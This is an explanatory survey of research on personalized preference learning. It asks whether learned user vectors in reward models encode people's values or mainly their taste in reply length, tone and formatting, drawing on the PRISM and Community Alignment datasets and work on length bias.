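# Do learned user preference vectors capture values or only presentation style?

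## How a model stores a user's preferences as a vector

Some personalized language models adapt their replies to each user with a user vector, a short list of numbers learned from that person's choices between alternative replies. It is an open question whether the vector captures what the person values or only their taste in how replies are written, such as length, tone and formatting. It may also contain very little information about the individual.

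Suppose a user asks a chatbot about weddings, school uniforms and Sunday shopping. Each time, she sees two candidate replies and picks the long, formal one, which also happens to defend tradition. After twenty such choices, the training procedure has to fit a vector of numbers to them. A liking for long, formal prose would explain all her choices, but so would a liking for tradition or a mixture of the two. These explanations predict different choices only later, when she sees a short, chatty reply that defends tradition and a long, formal one that argues against it.

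### Pairwise choices and the Bradley–Terry model

The raw material is pairwise feedback. A person picks one of two candidate replies, and the system records the prompt, the chosen reply, the rejected reply and, where personalization is the aim, an identifier for the person. A reward model turns these records into scores. It assigns a number r(x,y) to each reply y to a prompt x, so that replies people prefer get higher numbers. The usual link between scores and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

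P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of two points gives 0.88. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* that different users' learned rewards may therefore have very different scales. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) give an extreme case in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*. If a person always picks the shorter of two replies, the best-fitting score difference is infinite. The size of a fitted reward therefore combines how much someone cares with how consistently they choose.

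The model ordinarily has one reward function for everybody. Li and colleagues show that when several people judge the same pair of replies, the fitted probability is the share of them who chose the first, so the majority's taste stands in for everyone's. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 51% of users prefer one answer and 49% the other. A system that always gives the more popular answer leaves 49% of users unhappy all the time, while one that gives each answer in proportion to its support leaves everybody unhappy about half the time.

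### The factored reward

A separate reward model for each person would avoid this, but it would need far more choices than most people will ever make. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, put the usual requirement at thousands of data points per user. Most methods therefore share nearly everything among users and leave a few numbers to the individual. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, write the common form as

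r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)ᵀ V w_u.

Here u is the user, x the prompt and y the reply. A pretrained model, frozen during training, turns the prompt and reply together into the embedding e(x,y), a list of d numbers. The raised ᵀ transposes the embedding into a row, so the whole product is a single number. V is the reward basis, a table with d rows and K columns. Each column is a direction in the embedding space along which a reply can score high or low, and all users share the same columns. The user vector w_u contains K numbers that set how much each column counts for user u. In the experiments of Eldagla and colleagues, d is 4,096, so with K set to 8 the basis has 32,768 shared numbers and each user adds eight.

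The product V w_u is a direction in the embedding space, and the user's reward measures how far a reply's embedding lies along it. If Δ = e(x,y⁺) − e(x,y⁻) is the difference between the embeddings of a chosen reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻, the Bradley–Terry probability that the user chooses y⁺ is σ(Δᵀ V w_u).

To apply this formula to the opening case, suppose the embedding has only two numbers, one for "long and formal" and one for "defends tradition", and the basis has one column for each. If the user's chosen reply scores one point higher on both in every pair, then Δ = (1, 1), and the probability of her choices depends only on the sum of her two weights. The vectors (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) all give 0.88, so more data of the same kind cannot distinguish them. They give different predictions when she compares the short, chatty defence of tradition with the long, formal attack on it,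 where Δ = (−1, 1). The style vector (2, 0) gives the defence of tradition a probability of 0.12, the tradition vector (0, 2) gives 0.88, and the even split gives 0.5. Several methods add a penalty on the squared size of the weights during training. Such a penalty would select the even split here whatever her actual preferences, because its squared size is the smallest of the three.

### Weights on a shared basis

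*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) takes the factored form from collaborative ranking, which predicts one person's preferences with the help of other people's. Suppose a table has a row for each user and a column for each possible reply. If tastes overlap enough, a few basic rows, mixed in different proportions, will reproduce the whole table. Nobody can list all possible replies, so LoRe replaces the basic rows with functions that can score any reply to any prompt. Training fits these functions together with each user's weights, which are the proportions for mixing them. For a new user, LoRe keeps the functions fixed and fits only the weights, using a handful of that user's choices.

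LoRe requires each user's weights to be non-negative and to sum to one, so every user is represented as a weighted average of the same basis columns. If one user likes formality and another dislikes it, the basis needs two columns for formality that point in opposite directions. Eldagla and colleagues drop the requirement and let weights take either sign.

PReF, the method of Shenfeld and colleagues, likewise writes a user's reward as a weighted sum of base functions. Its distinctive feature is how it learns a new user's weights, by asking 10 to 20 questions that each offer a choice between two replies. It composes each question so that the answer is as uncertain as possible under the current estimate of those weights. Barreto and colleagues use the same architecture in their reward-feature models. They stress that, with the shared features frozen, fitting a new user is ordinary logistic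 regression, which has no misleading local solutions.

Eldagla and colleagues split each user vector into a part shared by all users and a per-user deviation, w_u = w̄ + δ_u. The shared part, w̄, gives the population direction, V w̄. If nearly everyone likes long and formal replies, that preference belongs in w̄, and δ_u for the user in the opening case should contain only what sets her apart from the rest. Setting every δ_u to zero leaves one reward model for the whole population, which researchers can compare with the full model to measure what the deviations add.

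### A latent variable inferred from a few choices

The methods above optimize the user vector directly, whereas variational preference learning, Poddar and colleagues' method, computes it with a network called an encoder. The encoder takes a batch of one person's choices and outputs a probability distribution over a hidden variable z. A reward model then scores replies given z. The system is trained to make the person's choices probable given z while keeping the distribution of z close to a fixed prior distribution. It needs no refitting for a new user, because the encoder can process their choices directly, and the spread of the distribution indicates how much uncertainty remains about their preferences.

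Here the network can learn any way of using z to compute the reward, which need not be a weighted sum. Poddar and colleagues leave open what z represents. They suggest it could represent a person's lived experience or the style of reply that person would like, which are close to the two possibilities in question, values and presentation style. Their main example is about style, with one group of users preferring detailed replies and another preferring concise ones.

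### Soft tokens in front of the prompt

A language model converts each token of text (a word or part of a word) into a vector before processing it. Soft tokens are extra vectors of the same size that correspond to no word and that training can adjust freely. Li and colleagues' personalized version of direct preference optimization (DPO) gives each user a block of soft tokens, which the system places in front of the prompt. DPO trains the language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. Instead, it applies the Bradley–Terry formula to an implicit reward, which measures how much more probable the tuned model makes a reply than the original model did.

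Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, used this method with ten soft tokens per user, built as e_u = V·w_u. The letters are reused from the factored reward, but here V is a bank of K shared blocks of soft tokens and e_u is the user's mixture of those blocks, while w_u is again a list of K weights. Li and colleagues also describe a simpler variant, e_u = e_0 + o_u, which adds a personal offset o_u to a generic block e_0. Training uses every choice twice, once with the user's own block and once with the generic one, so that the generic block captures what users have in common. New users get the generic block alone.

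A controlled test by Li and colleagues shows what such a vector can store. Using summaries of Reddit posts, they replaced ten annotators' real choices with simulated ones, in which seven annotators always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter. After training, the model wrote markedly longer summaries for the seven. For the three, it gave empty replies, the shortest possible, although the training data contained none. The soft tokens had stored a preference about length, the only preference in the simulated choices, whereas real choices rarely reflect just one.

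A user's preferences can also be recorded in a written profile. In one condition of their experiment, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o condense a participant's demographics, stated preferences and past conversations into a short description, which they placed in the prompt. Anyone can read such a description and dispute a line of it, whereas the content of a user vector can be inferred only from the scores or text it produces.

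### Why single coordinates have no fixed meaning

Without further constraints, the algebra of the factored reward does not support reading a single coordinate of a user vector as the weight a person gives to a value such as tradition. Barreto and colleagues encourage this kind of reading when they suggest that each learned feature can count as a criterion people use, and each weight as how much a given person values it.

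If R is any invertible K-by-K matrix, replacing the basis V with VR and every user vector w with R⁻¹w leaves their product unchanged, because (VR)(R⁻¹w) = Vw. Every reply therefore keeps the same score for every user, and no prediction changes. Eldagla and colleagues give this argument for their training objective, whose penalties also depend only on such products, so nothing in training favours one basis over another.

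The same predictions can come from different user vectors, depending on the basis. Suppose the two columns of V are a direction a for formality and a direction b for tradition, and two users have the vectors (3, 1) and (1, 3). The columns a + b and a − b form an equally good basis. In that basis the first user's vector becomes (2, 1), because 2(a + b) + (a − b) = 3a + b, and the second user's becomes (2, −1). The users differed on both coordinates in the original basis, but now have the same first coordinate. The similarity between whole user vectors also depends on the basis. In the original basis, the cosine between the two vectors, a common measure of similarity, is 0.6. Multiplying the first column by ten and dividing everyone's first coordinate by ten to compensate raises the cosine to 0.97 without changing the predictions.

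This freedom caused a practical problem for Shenfeld and colleagues, because it allowed either the user vectors or the base functions to grow very large during training. They added a penalty on the size of the user vectors, which keeps the scale stable. But rotating the coordinates leaves a vector's size unchanged, so the penalty doesn't determine the directions of the axes. LoRe's constraint is more restrictive, since the transformed weights must again be non-negative and sum to one, but it still doesn't attach a human concept to any column. The weights behind soft tokens have the same freedom as those in the factored reward, for the same algebraic reason.

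The direction V w_u and the population direction V w̄ stay the same under every change of basis, so they are the objects one can interpret. Researchers who want separate axes can still derive them from such quantities, and Eldagla and colleagues propose using the main axes along which users' deviations V δ_u vary. For the user in the opening case, it makes sense to ask how her whole direction scores two replies that differ only in their defence of tradition. A fixed coordinate for tradition would not have helped if her choices never separated tradition from formality, because a better basis cannot remove an ambiguity in the data.

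### Values

Answering the question requires a definition of value that a taste for long replies does not automatically meet. Here, a value is a lasting belief about what matters or how to live that guides judgments across many topics. This definition follows the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory of basic values is among the best known. Schwartz (2022) describes values as beliefs that are tied to feeling, refer to desirable goals, and serve as standards for judging actions, people and events. Values also apply across situations, unlike attitudes, which concern specific objects. For example, wanting a church wedding is an attitude, but if the same person also favors inherited custom in schooling, dress and food, there is some reason to think they hold a value.

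Schwartz distinguishes ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. He arranges them in a circle, with compatible values close together and conflicting ones opposite. The circle has two dimensions: openness to change versus conservation, and self-enhancement versus self-transcendence. Tradition belongs to conservation, together with conformity and security. In his theory, people rank their values, and the trade-off between values that compete in a given situation guides their actions. A user vector that held an attachment to tradition should therefore also weigh in favour of conformity and security, and against stimulation and self-direction where these conflict with custom.

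Research on language models more often uses two dimensions from the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. According to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), the first, traditional versus secular-rational values, measures how important religious doctrine is in a society. The second, survival versus self-expression values, indicates how free people are from obligations to kin when they plan their lives. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) applies both dimensions to chatbot replies and describes the second as a contrast between individual autonomy and economic and physical security. In its study of human preferences, each hand-picked reply has a score of 1, 0.5 or 0 on a dimension, and a person's position is the average score of the replies they chose. Unlike the coordinates of a user vector, these positions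 have meanings that people defined in advance.

Tradition and security are neighbours in Schwartz's circle of values, but Inglehart and Welzel put them on separate axes. Inglehart and Welzel also map whole societies, whereas Schwartz describes the priorities of individuals. Anyone who claims that a user vector captures "traditional values" should therefore say which scheme they mean.

### Presentation style and answering style

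Presentation style is the length, tone, formatting, confidence and reading level of a model's reply, as distinct from its content. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user writes that they are struggling with a loss. One reply is about drawing strength from their faith, and another is about healing taking time. The two replies can have the same length and warmth but differ in religious content. The religious reply could also run to one sentence or to five paragraphs with headings without any change in its religious content. The distinction is not always this clear, since a preference for a respectful tone, for instance, may come from a value.

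Two fields use the phrase "response style" for different things. When Shenfeld and colleagues write of adjusting response styles to a user, they mean the way a model's replies are written, whereas survey psychologists mean a habit of the person filling in a questionnaire. *What If Applicants Fake Their Responses?* defines response styles as tendencies to prefer certain categories of a rating scale whatever the content of the question. Some people favour the ends of the scale, some the midpoint, and some agree with almost any statement. Research reviewed there suggests that these habits are stable over time and consistent across questionnaires on different traits, so they can easily be mistaken for a genuine trait. Here, "answering style" refers to the psychologists' sense.

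Answering style is a property of the person judging the replies, unlike presentation style, which is a property of the reply itself. On a rating slider, answering style might appear as a run of scores near the top whatever the replies contain. In pairwise choices, the counterpart would be a habit of picking whichever reply comes first. *The Relationship of Insufficient Effort Responding and Response Styles* defines answering style more broadly, as any systematic tendency to answer on a different basis from the one the items are designed to measure. By that definition, someone who picks the longer reply without reading either one has an answering style, while someone who reads both and enjoys the longer one has a taste in presentation. The recorded choices of these two people could be identical, and so could their user vectors.

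### The PRISM and Community Alignment datasets

Much of the evidence on real users comes from two public datasets that record who made each choice. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,011 conversations between 21 language models and 1,500 people from 75 countries, recruited in late 2023. Participants first described their values in their own words and rated how much different features of AI behaviour mattered to them. The researchers then asked each participant to have two conversations on any subject, two on something important to them or representative of their values, and two on something controversial in their community. For each opening prompt, participants rated up to four replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without seeing the underlying score of 1 to 100, and continued with the model they had rated highest. The researchers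 instructed the models to keep replies to 50 words or fewer, partly so that length would not distort the ratings. This reduces the confusion over length in the opening case, though tone and confidence could still vary.

Community Alignment, which Zhang and colleagues released, is larger than PRISM. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Annotators chose among four replies that a model had generated to be diverse, and they explained their choice in writing for 44% of the comparisons. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM, which gives more data for estimating each user's vector. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can directly compare different users' choices from the same set of replies.

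## The case that user vectors capture values

On the most ambitious reading, a user vector records some of what a person believes is important. The argument for this reading is that people hold different values, that these affect which reply they choose when a question is contested, and that the differences are few enough in kind to fit into a short vector. On this argument, if a vector fitted to someone's choices on some topics also predicts their choices on new topics, it must have picked up their values.

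### Values in people's choices and ratings

Poddar and colleagues object to a single shared reward model because social, moral and political values inform people's preferences, and one model cannot represent them all. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, goes further and argues that values and beliefs underlie all preferences, citing political ideology, risk tolerance, privacy and moral frameworks. On this account, even a preference that looks stylistic may reflect a worldview. Someone who likes replies that admit uncertainty may do so out of epistemic humility, while someone who likes confident assertions may view authority and expertise differently. These cases are plausible but offered without any measurement of how common they are, and the same paper says that expertise, urgency and the type of task also shape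 preferences. They are a reason to look for values in people's choices, but a given choice may not reflect any.

Better evidence comes from work that encodes values in words. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had a language model read some of a person's ratings and write a "value profile", a short description of the values that might explain them. A second model, the decoder, used the profile to predict the person's ratings of other items. The researchers trained the decoder on half of the raters and tested it on the other half. They measured its loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the rating the person chose. The information a profile supplies is how much it lowers this loss compared with a decoder given no information about the rater.

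Five of the six datasets record real people's answers to American and British opinion questions, their judgments of hate speech and toxicity, and their chat preferences in PRISM. In the sixth, ValuePrism, a written value, right or duty stands in for each rater. On the four largest datasets, the profiles kept more than 70% of the information that the decoder could extract from the ratings. They were also more informative than demographics everywhere except on the American opinion questions, where political affiliation was a strong predictor. The decoder's predictions changed sensibly with the content of the profile. For choosing not to get a vaccine, it gave "immoral" a 94% probability under a profile that put the collective good first, and "moral" a 92% probability under one that prized individual liberty.

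The same experiments suggest that people's values can differ in only a few ways, at least on some subjects. Sorensen and colleagues limited the whole population to two profiles and assigned each rater to the better fit. Two profiles kept 60% of the usable information about toxicity judgments and 51% of the usable information about American opinions, and eight did roughly as well as a separate profile for everyone. On the opinion questions, one of the two groups consisted mostly of self-described liberals and the other almost entirely of conservatives, although the method had no access to anyone's politics. The two profiles kept less of the information about hate speech and moral judgments, but still at least 20%.

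Shenfeld and colleagues found something similar with PReF, where adding base functions beyond six improved accuracy little on data derived from PRISM. But a small number of dimensions would be as consistent with tastes as with values. To support their assumption that preferences have few dimensions, Shenfeld and colleagues cite a study about music that found five factors.

The opinion surveys are the strongest part of this evidence because everyone chose among fixed answers, so tone and formatting did not vary from person to person. On PRISM, where people chose between written replies, the group profiles were different, with descriptions such as "Appreciates simplicity" and "Appreciates nuanced and comprehensive answers". PRISM supplied only about 8,000 ratings, too few for a confident comparison, but the contrast suggests that people can have strong and predictable values that their choices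 between chatbot replies mostly don't reveal.

Some of the other profiles are ambiguous too. The two groups in the toxicity data differed in their general tolerance for offensive language. That difference could reflect a moral conviction or an answering style, meaning a habit of setting a high or low threshold for calling anything toxic. Sorensen and colleagues warn that several values might explain the same ratings, in which case the model that writes the profile may choose among them arbitrarily.

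### Predicting choices on new prompts and for new users

The evidence for user vectors themselves is that they successfully predict users' choices. Much of it comes from variational preference learning, reward-feature models and PReF, together with PLUS, which describes users in text. Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025) introduced PLUS in *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*. They trained a language model to summarize a user's past choices and a reward model to score replies using that summary. The summarizer is rewarded when the reward model predicts the user's choices well, so it learns to include whatever helps prediction.

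The tests differ greatly in whose choices they predicted:

| Method and test | Users | What determined their choices | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational preference learning, two users | Simulated by a rule | Scores for helpfulness or honesty | 74.8% accuracy, against 49.8% for a shared model |
| Variational preference learning, four users | Simulated by a rule | Scores for one of four such qualities | 61.5%, against 53.5% |
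| Reward-feature models, 500 new users | Simulated by a formula | 13 measurable features of the text | 70.5% after 10 choices, against 62.6% |
| PReF, style traits | 84 users played by GPT-4o | Two style traits each | 83% win rate after 10 choices |
| PReF, PRISM profiles | About 1,500 users played by GPT-4o | Values, style and demographics together | 80.2% win rate after 10 choices |
| PReF, volunteers | 28 real people | Their own preferences | 67% win rate after 15 choices |
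| PLUS, pets | Simulated by a rule | A liking for cats or for dogs | 99.8%, against 44.2% |
| PLUS, helpfulness or honesty | Simulated by a rule | Scores for either quality | 69.4%, against 58.1% |
| PLUS, PRISM, new conversations | Real people seen in training | Their own preferences | 62.9%, against 59.8% |
| PLUS, PRISM, new users | 308 real people | Their own preferences | 59.7%, against 62.9% |

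A win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the personalized reply to an ordinary one, so 50% means no benefit. A language model judged the replies in PReF's simulations, and the volunteers themselves judged them in the human test.

Each simulated user in variational preference learning picked whichever reply GPT-4 had scored higher on a chosen quality. These users had no values in the sense of lasting beliefs about how to live. Many people value honesty, but an experiment with users who always pick the reply with the higher honesty score shows only that the method can recover that rule. Poddar and colleagues also removed the pairs on which all users agreed. With two users, a shared model is then right about one whenever it is wrong about the other, which explains why the baseline scored near 50%. The same simulated users appeared in training and testing, so the experiment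 covered new prompts but no new users. When Nam and colleagues ran the method on the two-user task with a different base model, the gain nearly disappeared, with the method scoring 58.4% and a shared reward model 58.1%.

Barreto and colleagues tested their method on new users, with prompts outside the training data. They defined each user by a like or dislike for each of 13 features, which makes 2¹³ = 8,192 possible users. The features included reply length, punctuation, proportion of vowels, alliteration, the share of adjectives and the share of words repeated from the prompt. Accuracy rose from 55% after one choice to 79% after 90. In a second test, existing reward models stood in for users, eight on one dataset and ten on another, and the method matched or beat the baselines in most cases. Those reward models were trained on feedback from groups of real people and reflect their preferences,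 but the test doesn't show what the models differ on.

PReF fitted vectors to real volunteers, but those vectors could capture little besides style. Shenfeld and colleagues had learned the base functions from simulated users with tastes in length, formality, humour, engagement, politeness, enthusiasm and confidence. When they asked GPT-4 to label the main axes of the learned functions, it produced descriptions such as "Informal vs. Formal". The volunteers were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, and the 67% win rate has a 95% confidence interval of 57.4% to 76.6%. The experiment is good evidence that 15 choices can reveal a real person's taste in presentation. It could hardly have detected a commitment to tradition or equality, because nothing in the training of the base functions required a direction for such values.

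Nam and colleagues report accuracy gains of 11–77% for PLUS, all from simulated users. The 77% gain is from a task about pets, in which half the users like to hear about cats and half about dogs, though the accuracies in the table imply a larger relative gain. A liking for cats is neither a value nor a presentation style, but the result shows that a learned representation can store a preference about content.

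A variant of that task is closer to the argument from transfer. Nam and colleagues trained each method on cats and dogs, then tested it on new users who cared about birds or rabbits. PLUS was right 93.7% of the time, while variational preference learning fell to 44.8%, no better than guessing. PLUS's text summary could name an animal that did not appear in training, whereas the variational method's vector had learned to separate cat lovers from dog lovers. A vector might fail in the same way on values that were never contrasted in its training data.

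On the real choices in PRISM, the advantage of PLUS shrank to 3.1 percentage points for people already seen in training. The test set had about 1,000 choices, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points. A model that estimates the spread of preferences in the population, but does not distinguish between individuals, reached 61.8%, only 1.1 points behind PLUS. For new users, the ordinary shared model beat PLUS, variational preference learning (59.1%), and even a model that had read users' own ratings of what they wanted from an AI system (62.3%). Nam and colleagues attribute this to PRISM being small relative to the variety of its users. They also report that GPT-4o's replies to new users won 72% of comparisons when it had read a PLUS summary, but the judge was the model that had read users' ratings, and that model predicts real choices only about 62% of the time.

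Other methods that describe users in text have made modest gains with real people. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) infers written personas from users' choices. Its benchmark covers 854 users of PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbot replies. The personas improved a language model's accuracy in predicting choices on Chatbot Arena by 4.4%. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) derives a new persona and scoring criteria for each situation. It reports an average improvement of 2.31% on personalized benchmarks, and about 3% more from combining several scoring attempts with the preferences of similar users. LoRe, as Eldagla and colleagues explain, also aims to predict diverse preferences better than its base reward model. Its reported accuracy has since needed correction.

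Even the examples in this literature mostly concern taste. To show how preferences vary within one person, *P-GenRM* describes a user who wants brief replies while driving and expressive ones in casual settings. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) illustrates a conflict between two users, one who prefers a formal reply and another who prefers a casual one.

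### Users simulated from written traits

Shenfeld and colleagues had a good reason to simulate users. PReF needs many people to judge the same pairs of replies in order to learn a shared basis, and they point out that most datasets lack such overlap. In PRISM, for example, participants wrote their own prompts and saw their own sets of replies. Simulation fills in the missing judgments, and they cite earlier work in which the judgments of a language model playing PRISM participants correlated highly with human preferences. Barreto and colleagues simulated users so that they could control how many users there were and how much those users disagreed, and know the true preferences exactly.

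But the written traits limit what such an experiment can find. For PReF's style-trait data, Shenfeld and colleagues simulated each user by instructing GPT-4o to prefer, say, verbose and formal replies, and it applied that instruction to every prompt. They also used the traits to write the replies, so one might be long and formal and the other engaging and confident. The replies therefore differed in the same traits as the users. Real users are less consistent, and the replies they see may barely differ in anything they care about. High accuracy in the simulation shows that the method can recover a stable preference when the data express it clearly, but not which preferences real people have.

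PReF's other simulation looks more favorable to the values view, because its profiles came from real participants and the prompts were controversial. The sample profile that Shenfeld and colleagues print includes a statement of values about being kind, honest and fair. It also includes a request for concise answers, the participant's age, religion and employment, and ratings of different features of AI behaviour, with 100 for fluency and factuality and 0 for "values". GPT-4o read all of this. If it chose the shorter reply, a user vector that captured only the preference for concision could predict that choice. The 80.2% win rate doesn't show how much each part of the profile contributed.

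Some evidence suggests that style would dominate values. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) tests whether reward models and language models can follow a user profile that combines answers to the World Values Survey with separate style preferences. When the two conflicted and the profile did not rank them, reward models of all sizes tended to follow the style preferences. These models read the preferences as text, so the result does not apply directly to learned vectors. But it does mean that a simulated user whose profile contains values may not choose according to them.

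Using a single language model to simulate every user may also make people look simpler than they are. The finding that six base functions suffice for the PRISM profiles could reflect how GPT-4o interprets profiles as much as how 1,500 people differ. Researchers can now test this finding on real choices using the overlapping judgments in Community Alignment.

### From successful prediction to values

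If a user vector predicted real people's choices on new topics much better than a shared model did, that would rule out the rival explanation that the vector had stored attitudes to particular things. Someone's liking for church weddings does not by itself predict what they want to read about school uniforms. The vector would have to hold something stable and general.

Accurate predictions on new topics don't show whether a user vector captures values or style. One user's vector could put a weight of 2 on brevity alone, and another's could put the same weight on tradition alone. When two replies on a new topic differ by one point on the feature a user cares about, each vector gives its owner's preferred reply a probability of 0.88. In the reward-feature experiments, the models transferred to new prompts and to 500 new users, although all the users were simulated and none had any values.

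Transfer to a very wide range of topics may count slightly against the values view, because almost any two replies differ in length or tone, but few pairs differ in their attitude to tradition. A vector that encodes a user's attachment to tradition should help with questions about weddings, schooling and religion, and hardly at all with questions about spreadsheets, whereas one that encodes a taste for brevity should help with all of them. Gains concentrated on topics where the value is at stake would therefore be better evidence of values than an equal gain everywhere.

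Nam and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict real choices in PRISM with and without a PLUS summary of the user. The summary raised its accuracy from 52.2% to 73% on controversial conversations, from 65.7% to 77.3% on conversations about participants' values, and from 65.9% to 72.1% across new users' conversations. This is probably the best evidence for the values view in any of these experiments, since the people were real and the gain was largest on contested subjects.

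The content of the summaries makes that reading doubtful. They mostly describe preferences for detail, brevity, balance and factual support, as one would expect from the summarizer's instructions, which listed verbosity, diversity and fluency as dimensions on which people vary and said to ignore the topics of past conversations. Without a summary, GPT-4.1 predicted better than GPT-4o, and adding one improved its predictions by only about 3 points on either kind of conversation and not at all for new users. The summaries may therefore have helped GPT-4o by describing what most people like in an answer to a controversial question, such as balance and explanation. Giving GPT-4o another user's summary would test this, because if that helped as much, the gain would not depend on information about the individual.

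To close the gap, the vector would have to predict choices between replies that take different positions but match in length, tone, formatting, confidence and reading level. A vector that captures only a preference for brevity gives a probability of 0.5 for two equally long replies, while the tradition vector still gives 0.88 if they differ by one point on tradition. The test should use real people, and its topics should be absent from the choices used to fit the vector, since a stored attitude toward a familiar topic could otherwise explain the success. The user's own vector would also need to predict the choices better than both the population direction and another user's vector. If it did, and if the positions it scored higher agreed with values the person had expressed in a separate survey, a preference for presentation style could no longer explain the result.

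## The case that user vectors mostly capture presentation style

On the style account, how much a user vector reflects a given preference depends on how often the paired replies differ in that respect. Nearly every pair differs in length or tone, but few bear on any particular value, so a few dozen choices reveal a person's taste in presentation well before they provide much evidence about anything else. This account is compatible with people holding values that sometimes determine their choices.

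### Why training would find style first

We can use the Bradley–Terry formula to measure the imbalance. Suppose Δ is the difference between two replies along one direction of the reward, and p is the probability the model gives to the user's choice. The information in a set of choices about the user's weight on that direction is the sum of p(1 − p)Δ² over all pairs, and the standard error of the estimated weight is one divided by the square root of that sum. At the start of training, the weights are zero, so p is 0.5 and each pair contributes 0.25Δ².

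A user vector can capture style better than values when the replies a user compares differ more often in style. For example, a user might choose between 20 pairs of replies that all differ by one point in length, while only two pairs differ by one point in their attitude to tradition. If the differences in length and attitude are unrelated, her choices provide 20 × 0.25 = 5 units of information about her weight on length and 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 units about her weight on tradition, giving standard errors of 0.45 and 1.41. If both true weights are 1, the length weight is more than two standard errors above zero, and the tradition weight is less than one. The first step of training also moves the length weight about ten times as far as the tradition weight. A penalty of half the squared weight, of the kind many methods use, widens the gap further, because the fitted vector keeps roughly 83% of the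 length weight and 33% of the tradition weight.

The argument depends on how much replies differ in values as well as how often. If the replies in the two pairs about tradition had been three points apart, those pairs would have supplied 4.5 units of information, nearly as much as all 20 differences in length.

The same imbalance can affect the shared basis. Training chooses its K columns to improve predictions over all users and all pairs, so a value that matters in a tenth of the pairs is less likely to get a column than a taste that matters in most of them. Pooling helps, since thousands of users' choices might reveal a direction for tradition that one person's choices could not. But each user's weight on that direction still has to come from her own few choices. *Drift* (2025), which introduces another personalization method, reports that PRISM has at most 50 instances per user and concludes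 that nobody could build a gold-standard reward model from them.

Annotators for HelpSteer 2, a general-purpose feedback dataset, rarely mentioned fairness or ethics when explaining their preferences. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) counted keywords in their explanations and in the survey where PRISM participants described what they wanted from AI. Words about fairness appeared in 11.5% of the PRISM survey records but only 0.7% of the HelpSteer 2 explanations, and words about ethics in 9.1% and 1.8%. This fits the claim that values rarely decide a choice. It gives less support to the claim that style does, because words about tone were also less common in the explanations (3.6%) than in the survey (25.5%). Annotators most often wrote about factual accuracy (25.1%) and directness (14.2%). Tone or length may have swayed them without their thinking of it as a reason, but the keyword counts can't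 show that.

### Length in people's choices and in reward models

Length is the style feature that researchers have studied most, partly because it is easy to measure. The best evidence that models learn it early in training comes from ordinary, non-personalized reward models. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) trained such models on three datasets. In WebGPT, where people compared long answers to questions, always picking the longer answer matched 55.7% of the recorded preferences, only slightly better than chance. Yet the trained model's scores correlated with length at 0.72 among answers to the same question, so a slight preference for length in the data had become the main thing the model measured.

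Singhal and colleagues then tracked how the models' confidence in each training pair developed. For most pairs it stayed close to zero, meaning that the model had learned almost nothing about them. The pairs it predicted confidently were largely those where the longer answer had won, and when it was confidently wrong, it had usually backed the longer answer. The researchers also tried removing the lean by balancing the data, so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. The results differed by dataset:

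| Dataset | Source of preferences | Accuracy before and after balancing | Correlation with length before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human judgments | 61.5%, then 52.6% | 0.72, then −0.13 |
| Stack | Upvotes on technical answers | 70%, then 61.9% | 0.55, then −0.09 |
| RLCD | Automatically generated | 80%, then 73.1% | 0.67, then 0.62 |

On WebGPT, the reward model trained on length-balanced data was barely better than guessing. On Stack, the balanced model still predicted preferences well above chance, and its scores did not correlate with length, so reward models can learn other features when the data contain them. RLCD does not fit this pattern, because the correlation with length remained even though the data were balanced.

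These experiments used seven-billion-parameter models, which are now small and old, but recent work still gives the same explanation. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, argues that a low-dimensional reward can represent a link between length and quality more easily than a subtler quality such as concision, and so gives that link disproportionate weight. *DynaCF* (2026) identifies formatting, confidence markers and template-like phrases as other such shortcuts. If a single reward score shared by all users favours features that are easy to represent, a user vector of eight or ten numbers probably does too, though none of this work measured a user vector.

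The evidence is less settled on how much people themselves prefer longer replies. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for models that judge replies, reports that human preference for longer replies was strongest in Hindi, where it reached 85.6% on the criterion of relevance. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a far weaker effect in the preference data it analysed, where chosen replies averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. The chosen replies also expressed slightly more joy and love, but length, sentiment and politeness each had only limited influence alone.

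A preference for longer replies isn't always about presentation. *One Bias After Another* (2026) cites earlier work that separates the effect of length into how desirable a reply is and how much information it carries. Someone who picks the longer of two answers about a medical symptom may want the extra facts. That would be a preference about content, though still not a value in Schwartz's sense.

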